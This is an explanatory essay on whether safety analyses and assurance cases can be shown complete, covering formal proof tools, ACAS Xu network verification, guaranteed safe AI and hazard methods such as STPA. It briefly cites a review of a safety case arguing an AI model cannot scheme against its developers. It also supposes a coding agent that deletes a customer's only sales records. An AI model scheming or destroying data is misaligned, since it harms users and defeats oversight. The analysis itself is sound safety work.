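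Viger, Murphy and colleagues point out in *A Lean Approach to Building Valid Model-Based Safety Arguments* that filling in a valid template is still error-prone and that somebody has to review the result by hand. They therefore extended the software to translate the finished argument into Lean and generate a proof for that particular argument, and they demonstrated this on two safety cases from the literature.

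*PLACIDUS* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to a family of infusion pumps with optional features, which come in 36 valid configurations. The claim was that a pump gives no dose while an alarm is active. As in the earlier alarm example, each alarm state found by searching the model became a case, but a single search covered all the configurations. A proof in Lean shows that splitting a finite set into its individual members always gives a complete list, so nobody had to check completeness separately for each pump. For the dose-rate alarm, a model checker (a program that explores the possible behaviours of a model) found no violation of the claim in any pump with that feature.

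The study shows that the method can work, but Murphy and colleagues designed the example themselves, and it is only part of an assurance case. Some evidence is still missing, including evidence that the formal property means the same as the English one. The list is also complete only for the alarm states in the model, so if a real pump has an alarm that the model lacks, that alarm gets no case.

The paper's prose also contains an error that a human reader can easily miss. It states the covering condition backwards, requiring the cases to lie inside the situation space, which even an empty list would satisfy. Murphy and colleagues proved in Lean that the template is valid, which would be impossible with the condition reversed, so the error is presumably only in the prose.

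In *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM*, Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues (2020) start from the view that nobody can fully formalise an assurance case, because people have to validate the formal models informally. Their tool, Isabelle/SACM, keeps ordinary text and formal proofs in one document. After each change, the tool checks that references still point to existing items of the right type.

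They tried it on Tokeneer, a system that guards the door to a secure area by checking a visitor's card and fingerprint. It has long served as a benchmark because its original developers had specified it formally and put it through an independent security assessment. Foster and colleagues rebuilt the specification in Isabelle, with 60 state variables and 38 main operations, and proved three security properties for which the original documents had only a semi-formal argument.

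In doing so they found that the original specification lacked a few invariants (conditions that every operation must preserve), and that the proofs did not go through without them. This is good evidence that machine checking can find omissions that careful specialists have missed. But these omissions were in a formal specification, and the proofs don't show whether the designers considered every way of getting through the door.

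A third approach applies to Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, including Bloomfield and Rushby, have users label the claims in an assurance case with an object, a property and an environment. One example claim is that ArduCopter, open-source autopilot software for drones (the object), is fit for purpose (the property) in its intended environment. A plug-in then translates the whole case into answer set programming, a form of logic programming that can treat a statement as false if nothing in the program supports it.

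A solver can then check the translated case for contradictions, such as a component that "has no vulnerabilities" and also "has residual security risks", provided somebody has written a rule that the two conflict. It can also check whether every object of a given type has a required property, which is a kind of completeness. In the ArduCopter case, one rule required every assessment to be finished, and the solver returned the security assessment as an exception.

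This check covers only the objects declared in the assurance case. If an assessment of radio interference was never declared, the check won't detect that it is missing. Murugesan and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an assurance case for a student called Tim, who is to drive a teenager to a football game. The case covers Tim's skill and record but omits the condition of his car. A rule that a safe journey requires a sound car would expose the omission, but someone would have to think of the car's condition to write that rule.

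### Does formalisation improve assurance cases?

In *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), Patrick Graydon asked whether such tools solve a problem that safety engineers actually have. He surveyed twenty papers that proposed some form of formalisation. Several claimed or implied benefits, but none offered substantial evidence for them. According to Graydon, only Rushby had openly called the benefit a hypothesis that needed testing.

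Eleven of the papers proposed putting some or all of an argument into symbolic logic. Only one tried to show that the errors a proof checker can catch really occur, and it relied on Greenwell and colleagues' study of three industrial safety cases. Graydon examined the 45 instances of fallacies recorded in that study, which included 16 of reasons that did not suit the claim, 10 of misleading language and 5 of missing key evidence. None of the kinds was strictly a formal fallacy, meaning an error that remains visible when meaningless symbols replace all the terms.

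A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it can't stop an author from asserting a bad premise, which considerably weakens the case for machine checking. In Graydon's example, the premises are that the Desert Bank is a bank, that banks are next to rivers, and that whatever is true of banks in this respect is true of each bank. A logic program concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. A person notices at once that "bank" is used in two senses, but the program cannot detect this. A proof checker also cannot determine whether a set in a formal argument contains everything that exists in the real world.

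Formalisation can also make an assurance case harder to understand, because many of the managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors who use assurance cases can't read formal logic. If they misunderstand the argument as a result, formalisation might cause more errors than it prevents. Graydon proposed experiments to find out. In one, some volunteers would review an argument for informal fallacies only, while others looked for formal ones as well. The experimenters would compare how long the two groups took and count the formal fallacies that the reviewers missed. Other experiments would measure how much work it takes to formalise an argument and how well people from different professions understand the result.

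His objection about readers applies less to the solver check than to a fully formal argument. The check needs formulas only for the situation space and the cases, and its output is a concrete situation. A bus driver who knows no formal logic can say whether "fog, wet road, nobody in sight" ever happens on the route. The check also takes little enough effort to be worth running even if it rarely finds anything.

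It is less clear whether a machine check would often find something important. A solver working from the Nimrod safety case's description of the aircraft would probably not have caught the missing fuel route or the non-existent fire suppression system.

The evidence since 2015 is mixed. In Tokeneer, a machine-checked proof did expose omissions. The evaluations of the Lean and answer-set tools are mostly demonstrations by their developers, although Murugesan and colleagues also report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate assurance cases in avionics and the nuclear industry. These results suggest that the tools are usable, but they don't show whether reviewers find more errors with the tools than without them, which is what Graydon wanted to know.

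*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) surveys earlier work and concludes that existing tools concentrate on the structure of an argument and give limited help with its content and evidence. It adds that most attempts to test the logic by machine look only for logical fallacies.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a human review of an argument that an AI model is unable to scheme (pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes). Two reviewers each tested the logic of every element in a separate branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work. The team's findings included missing side-claims, inadequately defined terms and an incomplete top-level claim.

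The missing side-claims show that real safety cases for AI contain gaps of a kind that formalisation can expose, because a proof checker rejects a step that lacks a necessary premise. This is some evidence against Graydon's suspicion that the problem is rare. But the reviewers found these gaps by reading, and they also found the badly defined terms, which a proof checker would have accepted.

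## Exhaustive verification of small neural networks

In the shuttle example, people wrote the list of cases and a solver checked it for gaps. A verifier for a neural network builds the list itself by dividing a range of inputs into pieces that together cover it. For small networks, this method can prove a claim about infinitely many inputs.

### How a finite proof covers infinitely many inputs

Most of these networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit adds up weighted values from the previous layer and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) give the example of a tiny network with one input x and two units, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The network's output y is their sum.

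Suppose the claim is that y never exceeds 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1. A verifier could proceed like this:

1. Over the whole range, each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the claim, because it ignores that the two units can't both output 1 for the same x.
2. Split the range at 0. For x from 0 to 1, the second unit outputs 0, so y is at most 1. For x from −1 to 0, the first unit outputs 0, so y is again at most 1.
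3. Both pieces are proved, and together they cover the range, so the claim holds for every x in it.

If the claim were that y never exceeds 0.8, the bound of 1 would still be too loose, so the verifier would split again. It could prove the claim for x from 0 to 0.5, but between 0.5 and 1 it could try x = 0.9, get y = 0.9, and report a counterexample.

This method is called branch and bound. The bounds may be too high but must never be too low, or the verifier could report a false claim as proven. The covering condition needs no separate argument, since the two parts of a split range always cover the whole range.

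A verifier can also split on whether a unit is on or off. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the output is a linear function of the input, and a standard method finds its exact maximum. The splitting can therefore always finish in principle, but 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations. In practice the verifier needs far fewer, since Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough for the bounds to determine whether the rest were on or off.

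### The 45 networks of ACAS Xu

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft that advises turns to avoid a collision. Its designers first stored the advice in a lookup table of over 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 MB.

Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

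Engineers had already run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out bad advice for inputs between those tested. Katz and colleagues therefore used their verifier, Reluplex, to check ten properties. For each property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. During the search, it lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only when repairs keep failing.

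| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (low scores are good) | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks |
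| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out on the one network tested |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated by the one network tested |
| Three more properties about specific regions | Each proved for the one network tested |

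The 35 violations turned out to come from an error in the property, not in the networks. They were acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice.

The first property alone took about 110 hours. Verifiers have become much faster since then. In a yearly competition with a limit of 116 seconds per combination, three tools settled all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu network and property, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

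### Working backwards from a collision

Each of the ten properties is about a single run of one network, and none is "the aircraft do not collide". In flight, the system runs every second, and its advice changes where the aircraft goes, which changes the next input.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this whole loop. They made the conditions easy for the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. An encounter counts as unsafe if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation left. Their method works backwards:

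1. Round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the networks. The networks then have only finitely many different inputs, and the program can simply run them all.
2. Divide the unsafe states into regions that cover every possibility. The first attempt used 1,267,200 regions.
3. For each region, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advice. Keep only the places where a network would really have given that advice.
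4. Repeat until no places are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km) apart, which is where encounters begin.

If tracing backward from every unsafe region eventually finds no earlier states, no encounter can end in an unsafe state. But within a minute the program found paths from a normal start to an unsafe state. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters on the original system, without rounding, and they were unsafe there too.

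In one encounter, the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but its own aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In another, more worrying encounter, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path. A system like this could prevent many collisions and still cause others.

Bak and Tran obtained a safety proof when they restricted the aircraft using the system to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes, but it holds only for the version with rounding. In the original system, they found an unsafe encounter at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

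They also tried random simulation, in batches of 1.5 million encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch had about 17 unsafe encounters on average. When the vertical gap was closing, the average was 0.07, so most batches had none. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, no unsafe encounter had the system's own aircraft flying faster than about 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

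These results don't contradict the earlier proofs. A network can advise a turn every time an intruder is directly ahead, as proved, and the turn can still come too late. The proofs covered every input in their regions, but the safety claim is about whole encounters. It is the same mistake as checking a coding agent's sessions one at a time when the harm takes two sessions. (Katz and colleagues never claimed that their ten properties added up to safety.)

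A property of single steps can establish that a system stays safe, if it is the right property. Suppose that every state in some set is safe, and that one step from any state in the set always leads back into the set. A system that starts there will then never leave it. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether verifiers can check this for small control systems, with the physics built into the network. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 12 instances, half of them by finding a violation. These systems have only two to six state variables, though. VNN-COMP concentrates on single runs of a network, so there is a separate competition for closed-loop behaviour, which Sasaki (2026) describes.

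### What a network's size says about the proof

VNN-COMP now includes networks far larger than those of ACAS Xu, which have about 13,000 parameters each. The largest, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, was already in the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The tool α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026, and in 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track.

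These figures are easy to misread because a proof's coverage depends on the input region as well as the network. For ACAS Xu, a property can cover a large part of the system's operating conditions. For an image classifier, a proof usually covers only one photograph and small changes to its pixels.

The number of inputs also affects the difficulty. One benchmark has image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the best tools settled 20 of its 21 instances. Another has image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs, and the winning tool settled 80% of its instances. That tool settled only 38 of 60 instances in a set chosen to be hard, even though researchers had trained those networks so that their robustness could be proved.

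One of the two networks in a language benchmark has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's designers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning, converted each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains all these points. A verifier can prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. But people want the network to recognise every way of asking the question, and a wording that the designers didn't generate may land outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

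### Errors in verifiers, and proofs that others can check

A verifier can have bugs or make rounding errors. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds intermediate results, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Reluplex checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error was too large, but Katz and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee correct answers.

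In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A new tool gave 955 such answers, which its author blames partly on a last-minute bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. The fourth-place tool gave 94, and the winner gave one.

False proofs are probably undercounted. Ladner and colleagues don't know the right answer in advance for most instances. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, they run the network on the counterexample to see which result is correct. This check misses the error if every tool wrongly reports a proof.

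One entrant, SobolBox, samples the network at many points, searches around the most extreme outputs, and may report that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its author says that such an answer isn't a proof, but SobolBox still got credit for 204 of them, and only two of its answers in the whole main track incurred a penalty. So we can't tell from a good score whether a tool proves properties or guesses well. Two benchmarks address this problem. One converts logical formulas with known answers into networks, and the other contains deliberately hidden counterexamples.

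Rounding can make it unclear what the right answer is. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a tiny amount, so a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to meet its limits exactly. If the output misses its limits by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer can't be used to penalise a tool that reported a proof. This is a sensible compromise, but many verifiers still model the network using exact real numbers, although the network rounds when it runs.

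A better remedy for bugs is to make the verifier output a proof certificate that a separate, simpler program can check. For the two-unit network, the certificate could be very short:

- For x from 0 to 1, the second unit is off, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- For x from −1 to 0, the first unit is off, so y = −x, which is at most 1.

The checker uses exact fractions to confirm that the two ranges cover everything from −1 to 1 and that each line is correct. It doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split, so a bug in that part of the verifier can't produce a false proof. The independent check of the Pythagorean triples proof worked much the same way. The drawback is length, since a certificate needs an entry for every piece, and Reluplex made over 1.5 million splits for its first property.

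VNN-COMP doesn't require certificates yet. Ladner and colleagues call them a longer-term goal and point to growing research on how to produce them. Certificates would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, which Bak and a colleague built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. Vibecheck came second in 2026 and has no recorded wrong answers, but as SobolBox illustrates, that is limited evidence that its 1,947 reported proofs are all sound. If a trusted checker could verify its certificates, it would matter much less who or what wrote the tool.

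A certificate would not have helped with the unsafe encounters in ACAS Xu, because aircraft could still collide even if every proof about its networks were correct.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from a network to an AI system and its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues set out a family of such approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which has three components:

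- a *world model*, which describes how the system's environment behaves and responds to it;
- a *safety specification*, which is the property the system should have;
- a *verifier*, which provides a proof or a comparable assurance that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Bak and Tran's analysis roughly fits this scheme. Their world model is the equations of motion plus the assumptions about sensors, obedience and the intruder. Their specification is that the aircraft never come too close, and their verifier is the backward search.

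The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model, so *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the model to include all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. This is the same covering condition, applied to a model of the world instead of a list of hazards, and the verifier can't check whether the model meets it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call these proposals "speculative". Their main reason is that nobody currently understands how AI components work internally well enough to assure that they are free of faults. This objection is about the verifier more than the world model. They would rather surround AI components with guards, which are simpler systems that monitor the components and step in. Their alternative still has the second problem, because some of the guards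 they discuss also need a model of the world.

They also say that complex systems often fail because their designers drew the boundary too narrowly and left out the wider social and technical setting. They don't make this point about guaranteed safe AI, but it bears more directly on the premise, because a world model also has a boundary and the proof covers only what is inside it.

Testing the world model's predictions would help developers support the premise, but it isn't enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of world models in general, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. A model that predicts ordinary days very well can also be wrong about the rare ones that matter.

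The proposal gives two answers to the worry about completeness. The first is that the world model doesn't have to be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will be used. This is a fair reply for a narrow system. For example, a model of the hospital shuttle can leave out the weather on another continent. But somebody still has to decide what is relevant, and the Nimrod safety case was wrong about what was relevant.

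The second answer is to overapproximate where feasible, by building a model that allows for more than can really happen. For example, the model could let the intruder turn in any direction at any moment, instead of assuming that it flies straight. A proof would then cover every manoeuvre. This is the strongest part of the proposal, because it handles unknown details without listing them.

However, a model can allow the intruder too much freedom. Bak and Tran note that a faster intruder that manoeuvres adversarially can clearly defeat the system, so the safety claim is false in a model that allows this. Developers have to find a model that is loose enough to include reality and tight enough to allow a proof. The proof also covers only what the model contains. If the model has one intruder that may turn in any way, the proof does not cover a second aircraft.

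Another approach is to expect the model to be wrong and keep correcting it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act, verify their behaviour against a simplified version of that model, and detect and correct departures from the specification. This is a research vision, though some of its parts have been demonstrated separately. It would also weaken the guarantee in one respect, because an agent may learn about an effect only after it has occurred.

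So the premise seems defensible for systems like the shuttle or a factory robot, where engineers can limit what reaches the system and overapproximate the rest. For the coding agent, the world model would have to include the packages it installs, the other programs on the machine, and whatever people do with the code it writes. Overapproximation helps little there, because a model that lets an installed package do anything also lets it delete the customer's files. Safety then can't be proved unless something outside the agent, such as a locked-down test machine, prevents the deletion.

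## Drawing up the list of hazards and looking for omissions

The checks described so far all start from something people have already written down, such as a set of variables, a type declaration or a range of inputs. Safety engineers have methods for producing that starting point. Most of these methods replace the open question "what could go wrong?" with a grid of narrower questions that a team can work through to the end. The team can still miss hazards, because people also choose the rows and columns of the grid.

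### Guide words, fault trees and failure modes

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team looks for ways a system could deviate from its design. The team lists the design's parameters, such as flow or temperature, and combines each with a fixed set of guide words: "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". For systems with software, teams often add "early", "late", "before" and "after". The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each combination that makes sense.

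For the shuttle, one parameter is braking force. The words "no" and "less" suggest failed and worn brakes, which the developers would probably have thought of anyway. "More" is a better prompt because a shuttle that brakes too hard can throw standing passengers to the floor, which people tend to overlook when they are worried about collisions and think only of too little braking.

With 20 parameters and 11 guide words there are 220 combinations. The team can show that it considered all of them, but that doesn't show that it chose the right parameters. If "direction of traffic in the lane" is a parameter, the guide word "reverse" prompts the team to consider the roadworks that the shuttle's developers overlooked. If the parameters describe only the shuttle's own speed, steering and brakes, none of the guide words will prompt the team to consider those roadworks.

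Fault trees work backwards from an accident. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised them in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, as Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, recount. The analyst writes the accident at the top and repeatedly works out what could cause each event, joining the causes with "and" or "or". For example:

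- The shuttle hits a pedestrian if somebody is in its path **and** it doesn't stop in time.
- It doesn't stop in time if the brakes fail, **or** the road is too slippery for its speed, **or** it doesn't detect the person.
- It doesn't detect the person if the camera misses them **and** the laser scanner misses them.

A program can then find all the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the accident. This tree has three, each combining a person in the path with failed brakes, a slippery road, or both sensors failing to detect them.

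The calculation covers everything in the tree, but every "or" relies on the claim that the listed causes are the only ones, which is the covering condition again on a small scale. The tree above omits the case where the shuttle detects the pedestrian but wrongly predicts that they will stay on the kerb, and no calculation on the tree would reveal this omission. The analyst also has to choose which accident to analyse, and a tree about collisions won't reveal that a passenger's coat could get caught in the door.

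Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the components instead. The analyst lists the ways each one can fail, traces the effects upwards through the system, and usually scores each failure for severity, likelihood and detectability. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, note that FMEA considers only one cause of an effect at a time, so it often works best together with fault trees. Because FMEA looks for failures, it can also miss accidents that happen without one, probably including the Nimrod's.

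### STPA applied to deleting a file

Nancy Leveson has developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) since 2004, partly to find accidents in which no component fails. Analysts describe the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, and then look for commands that could be unsafe. For the coding agent, the analysis could go like this:

1. List the losses to avoid. Here they include lost customer data, leaked secrets and a service that stops working.
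2. Draw the control structure. The customer instructs the agent, the agent issues commands to the operating system, and the operating system changes the files. Feedback comes back as command output and as the agent's report to the customer.
3. Take each control action and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

For the action "delete a file", step 3 might produce this:

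| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't delete when it should | It leaves a temporary file containing a password in a folder that it then publishes |
| It deletes when it shouldn't | It removes the customer's only copy of the sales records |
| It deletes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It removes the old database before the copy to the new one has finished |
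| The deletion stops too soon or goes on too long | It stops halfway through a package and leaves a broken installation, or follows a link and empties a second folder |

Step 4 is to look for possible explanations. The agent might delete the sales records because it mistook them for generated output, since they were in a folder called "tmp". It might have listed the folder's contents before the customer saved the records there. Or the customer might have written "clean this up" and meant the layout of the code. Every component works as designed in all three scenarios, and the scenarios need different safeguards. Checking the folder again just before deletion would help with the second but not the first, while a backup would help with all three.

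The four rows are exhaustive in one sense, since the agent either deletes a file or doesn't. The division of cyberattacks into "conventional" and "novel" is exhaustive in the same way. The row "deletes when it shouldn't" includes every wrongful deletion, but the analyst still has to think of the circumstances in which a deletion would be wrong. For example, another program might have the file open, or the file might be a log that an auditor will ask for next year.

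The list of control actions is a bigger problem. The shuttle has only a few, such as accelerating, braking, steering and opening the doors. The coding agent can run any command, so it can destroy a file without running a delete command, by overwriting it or by writing a script that removes it next week. Analysts could define the action by its effect, as "destroy data", which would cover all these routes but make it harder to tell whether a given command counts.

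The control structure can have gaps too. If the diagram connects two agents to the same repository, an analyst can easily see that they might overwrite each other's work. But if the diagram leaves out one of the agents, nothing in the method prompts the analyst to add it.

| Method | What the analyst can go through completely | What the method takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Every pairing of guide word and parameter | The design description and its parameters |
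| Fault tree | Every minimal combination of basic events in the tree | The accident, and the causes under each "or" |
| FMEA | Every listed failure of every listed component | The components and their ways of failing |
| STPA | Every pairing of control action and error type | The losses, the control structure and the control actions |

All four methods also depend on the analyst's imagination to fill in each cell. A team can write "no hazard" next to "reverse" only because nobody could think of one.

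### Do some methods find more than others?

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA in an experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. They divided the students at random into three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, and a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. After a training session on the method, the group had two hours to analyse the system and agree on a list of software safety requirements, meaning things the software must do or avoid to keep the system safe. The averages were:

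| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The three figures in the first column add up to 100%, so they show how the reported requirements were divided between the methods. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call this "recall", which normally means the share of everything there was to find, but nobody knows that total here. STPA's share was 44% of the reported requirements, and those may be nearly all the requirements there were to find or only a small part of them.

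STPA's lead doesn't seem to come only from the extra time. Relative to the same total, its lists had about 36% more entries than FMEA's, and the STPA groups took 23% more time. At 116 minutes, they had almost reached the time limit. The second column is less convincing because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner classified requirement types partly with a scheme from Leveson's book, and that scheme may favour her method. Each average also comes from only three lists, by students with little experience of safety analysis.

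Sulaman and colleagues found much less difference. They applied FMEA to a car's forward collision avoidance system that Sulaman and others had previously analysed with STPA, and got similar results. This may be because their version of FMEA also included software defects, interface errors and timing constraints. They may also have drawn on knowledge from the earlier analysis.

Other comparisons favour STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner cite one in which Leveson and colleagues used STPA to analyse an aircraft's wheel brakes and found hazards that the standard aviation process had omitted, especially those involving software, human factors and operations. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, which examines how each of a system's functions could fail.

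Some evidence suggests that STPA finds more hazards than other methods in systems with a lot of software, though part of that evidence comes from the method's inventor. But these comparisons only measure methods against each other, so a developer can't use them to work out how many hazards even the best method misses.

### Estimating how many hazards two teams missed

Two teams can estimate how many hazards they have missed by analysing the same system separately and checking how much their lists overlap. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

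Suppose team A finds 30 hazards in the shuttle, team B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. Team B therefore found 18 of team A's 30 hazards, or 60%. If it was equally good at finding the hazards that team A missed, its 24 hazards are 60% of the total, so the total is 40. In general,

estimated total = (A's hazards × B's hazards) ÷ hazards in common

which here is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different hazards, so about four are still missing. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough even if every assumption holds. Its standard error is about three hazards.

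The main assumption is independence, which means that team B's chance of finding a hazard is the same whether or not team A found it. Even teams that never talk to each other can violate this assumption if some hazards are easier to find than others. Suppose the shuttle has 60 hazards. Twenty are obvious, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each of them. The other 40 are obscure, and the chance is only 20%. On average, each team then finds 26 hazards, with about 18 in common, and the formula gives a total of 38. Between them the teams have found about 34, so the formula suggests that about four are missing, when about 26 are.

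The estimate is too low because both teams find the obvious hazards, and their agreement makes the lists look nearly complete. Shared blind spots also make it too low. Analysts often have similar training, read the same accident reports and work from the same description of the system, and a language model used as the second team was probably trained on those reports too. If the description leaves out the service gate on the shuttle's route, neither team is likely to list the lorries that come through it. A hazard that neither team could have found doesn't affect the three counts, so the formula can't account for it.

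The estimate can also be too high if the teams look for different kinds of hazard. If team A concentrates on mechanical faults and team B on software, their lists will overlap little. With nine hazards in common instead of 18, the estimated total would be 80 instead of 40. Somebody also has to decide which entries describe the same hazard. "Shuttle fails to stop on ice" and "braking distance too long in winter" might be one hazard or two. If a strict reviewer accepts only 15 matches instead of 18, the estimated total rises from 40 to 48 and the number missing from four to nine.

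Capture-recapture therefore seems more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If two teams with the same assignment produce very different lists, the combined list is probably far from complete. If the lists agree, they may be complete, or both teams may have missed the same hazards. In Greenwell and colleagues' review of industrial safety cases, the two reviewers of each case found considerably different flaws, which gives some cause for concern. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had three separate lists for each system, but they don't report how many requirements appeared on more than one, so their results can't provide an estimate.

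### Completeness claims for autonomous systems

Machine learning makes the list harder to complete, partly because it lets engineers build systems that respond to each situation differently. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of a mobile robot in an open work yard. A simple robot makes an emergency stop when something is in the way. A more capable one steers around the obstacle, which requires predicting how the obstacle will move, so its engineers need to know more about what the robot will meet. If they didn't think of bicycles, or of some other kind of moving object, the robot may make the wrong manoeuvre when it meets one.

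Adler and Klaes want assurance cases to record how engineers arrived at each assumption about the surroundings, for instance through a fault tree, and to argue that the set of assumptions is complete. One such assumption is that an infrared camera can detect a worker's body heat through whatever the worker is wearing. Traditional safety standards prescribe techniques for finding assumptions but do not spell out the argument that those techniques find them all.

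Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include a hazard analysis template in their set of safety case templates for autonomous systems, written for Dstl, a British defence research laboratory. The template has three claims about inputs (that the risk criteria, the process and the people are suitable) and three about results (that the analysis identifies all relevant scenarios, all credible causes and all potential controls). Developers can leave out very unusual causes as not credible, but they have to justify doing so.

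The suggested evidence for "all relevant scenarios" includes minutes of review meetings, simulation results, incident reports from operation, and an analysis of the operational design domain. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to show that a qualitative analysis is complete, and they ask developers to show that they used all reasonable means to make it so. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the same gap as in the infusion pump's safety case.

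They acknowledge this problem in their list of defeaters for the template: "Completeness of analysis is difficult to justify." They suggest involving a wider range of experts and running simulations. Both can reveal more hazards. Simulations may help particularly with interactions that nobody thought of, though a simulator contains only the kinds of objects and behaviour that its developers put in.

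They also describe difficulties specific to machine learning:

- **Training data:** The data largely take the place of detailed written requirements, so a situation missing from the data is also a missing requirement. Developers can label a group of images as edge cases for a particular hazard and check that the group is there. But they can't trace those images to a specific part of the trained model, so it is hard to show that the model handles such cases in general.
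- **Checklists:** Lists of hazards from earlier systems may assume a human operator who can step in.
- **Changing behaviour:** People may act differently around an autonomous vehicle once they know what it is, so a list that was complete at launch can become incomplete.

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that these templates need a more systematic decomposition. Their framework, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, divides a vehicle's development into three phases (requirements, testing, and after deployment) and then into 15 stages. For each stage, developers examine five factors (people, machines, methods, materials and organisational environment). They also have to show that they have measured the quality of each factor, which makes ten subcases per stage and at least 150 in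 total.

Chen and colleagues write that this ensures "exhaustive coverage of safety arguments". The grid divides up the work of building the vehicle, not the situations the vehicle will meet. It may well cover the development process, and it could reveal, for example, that nobody is responsible for handling incidents. The people who plan the tests have a subcase, which contains their CVs and a check of their qualifications. Roadworks that send traffic into the wrong lane have no subcase of their own, so they have to appear somewhere in the requirements. The claim that the requirements for the operational design domain are "complete and correct" relies on a review report.

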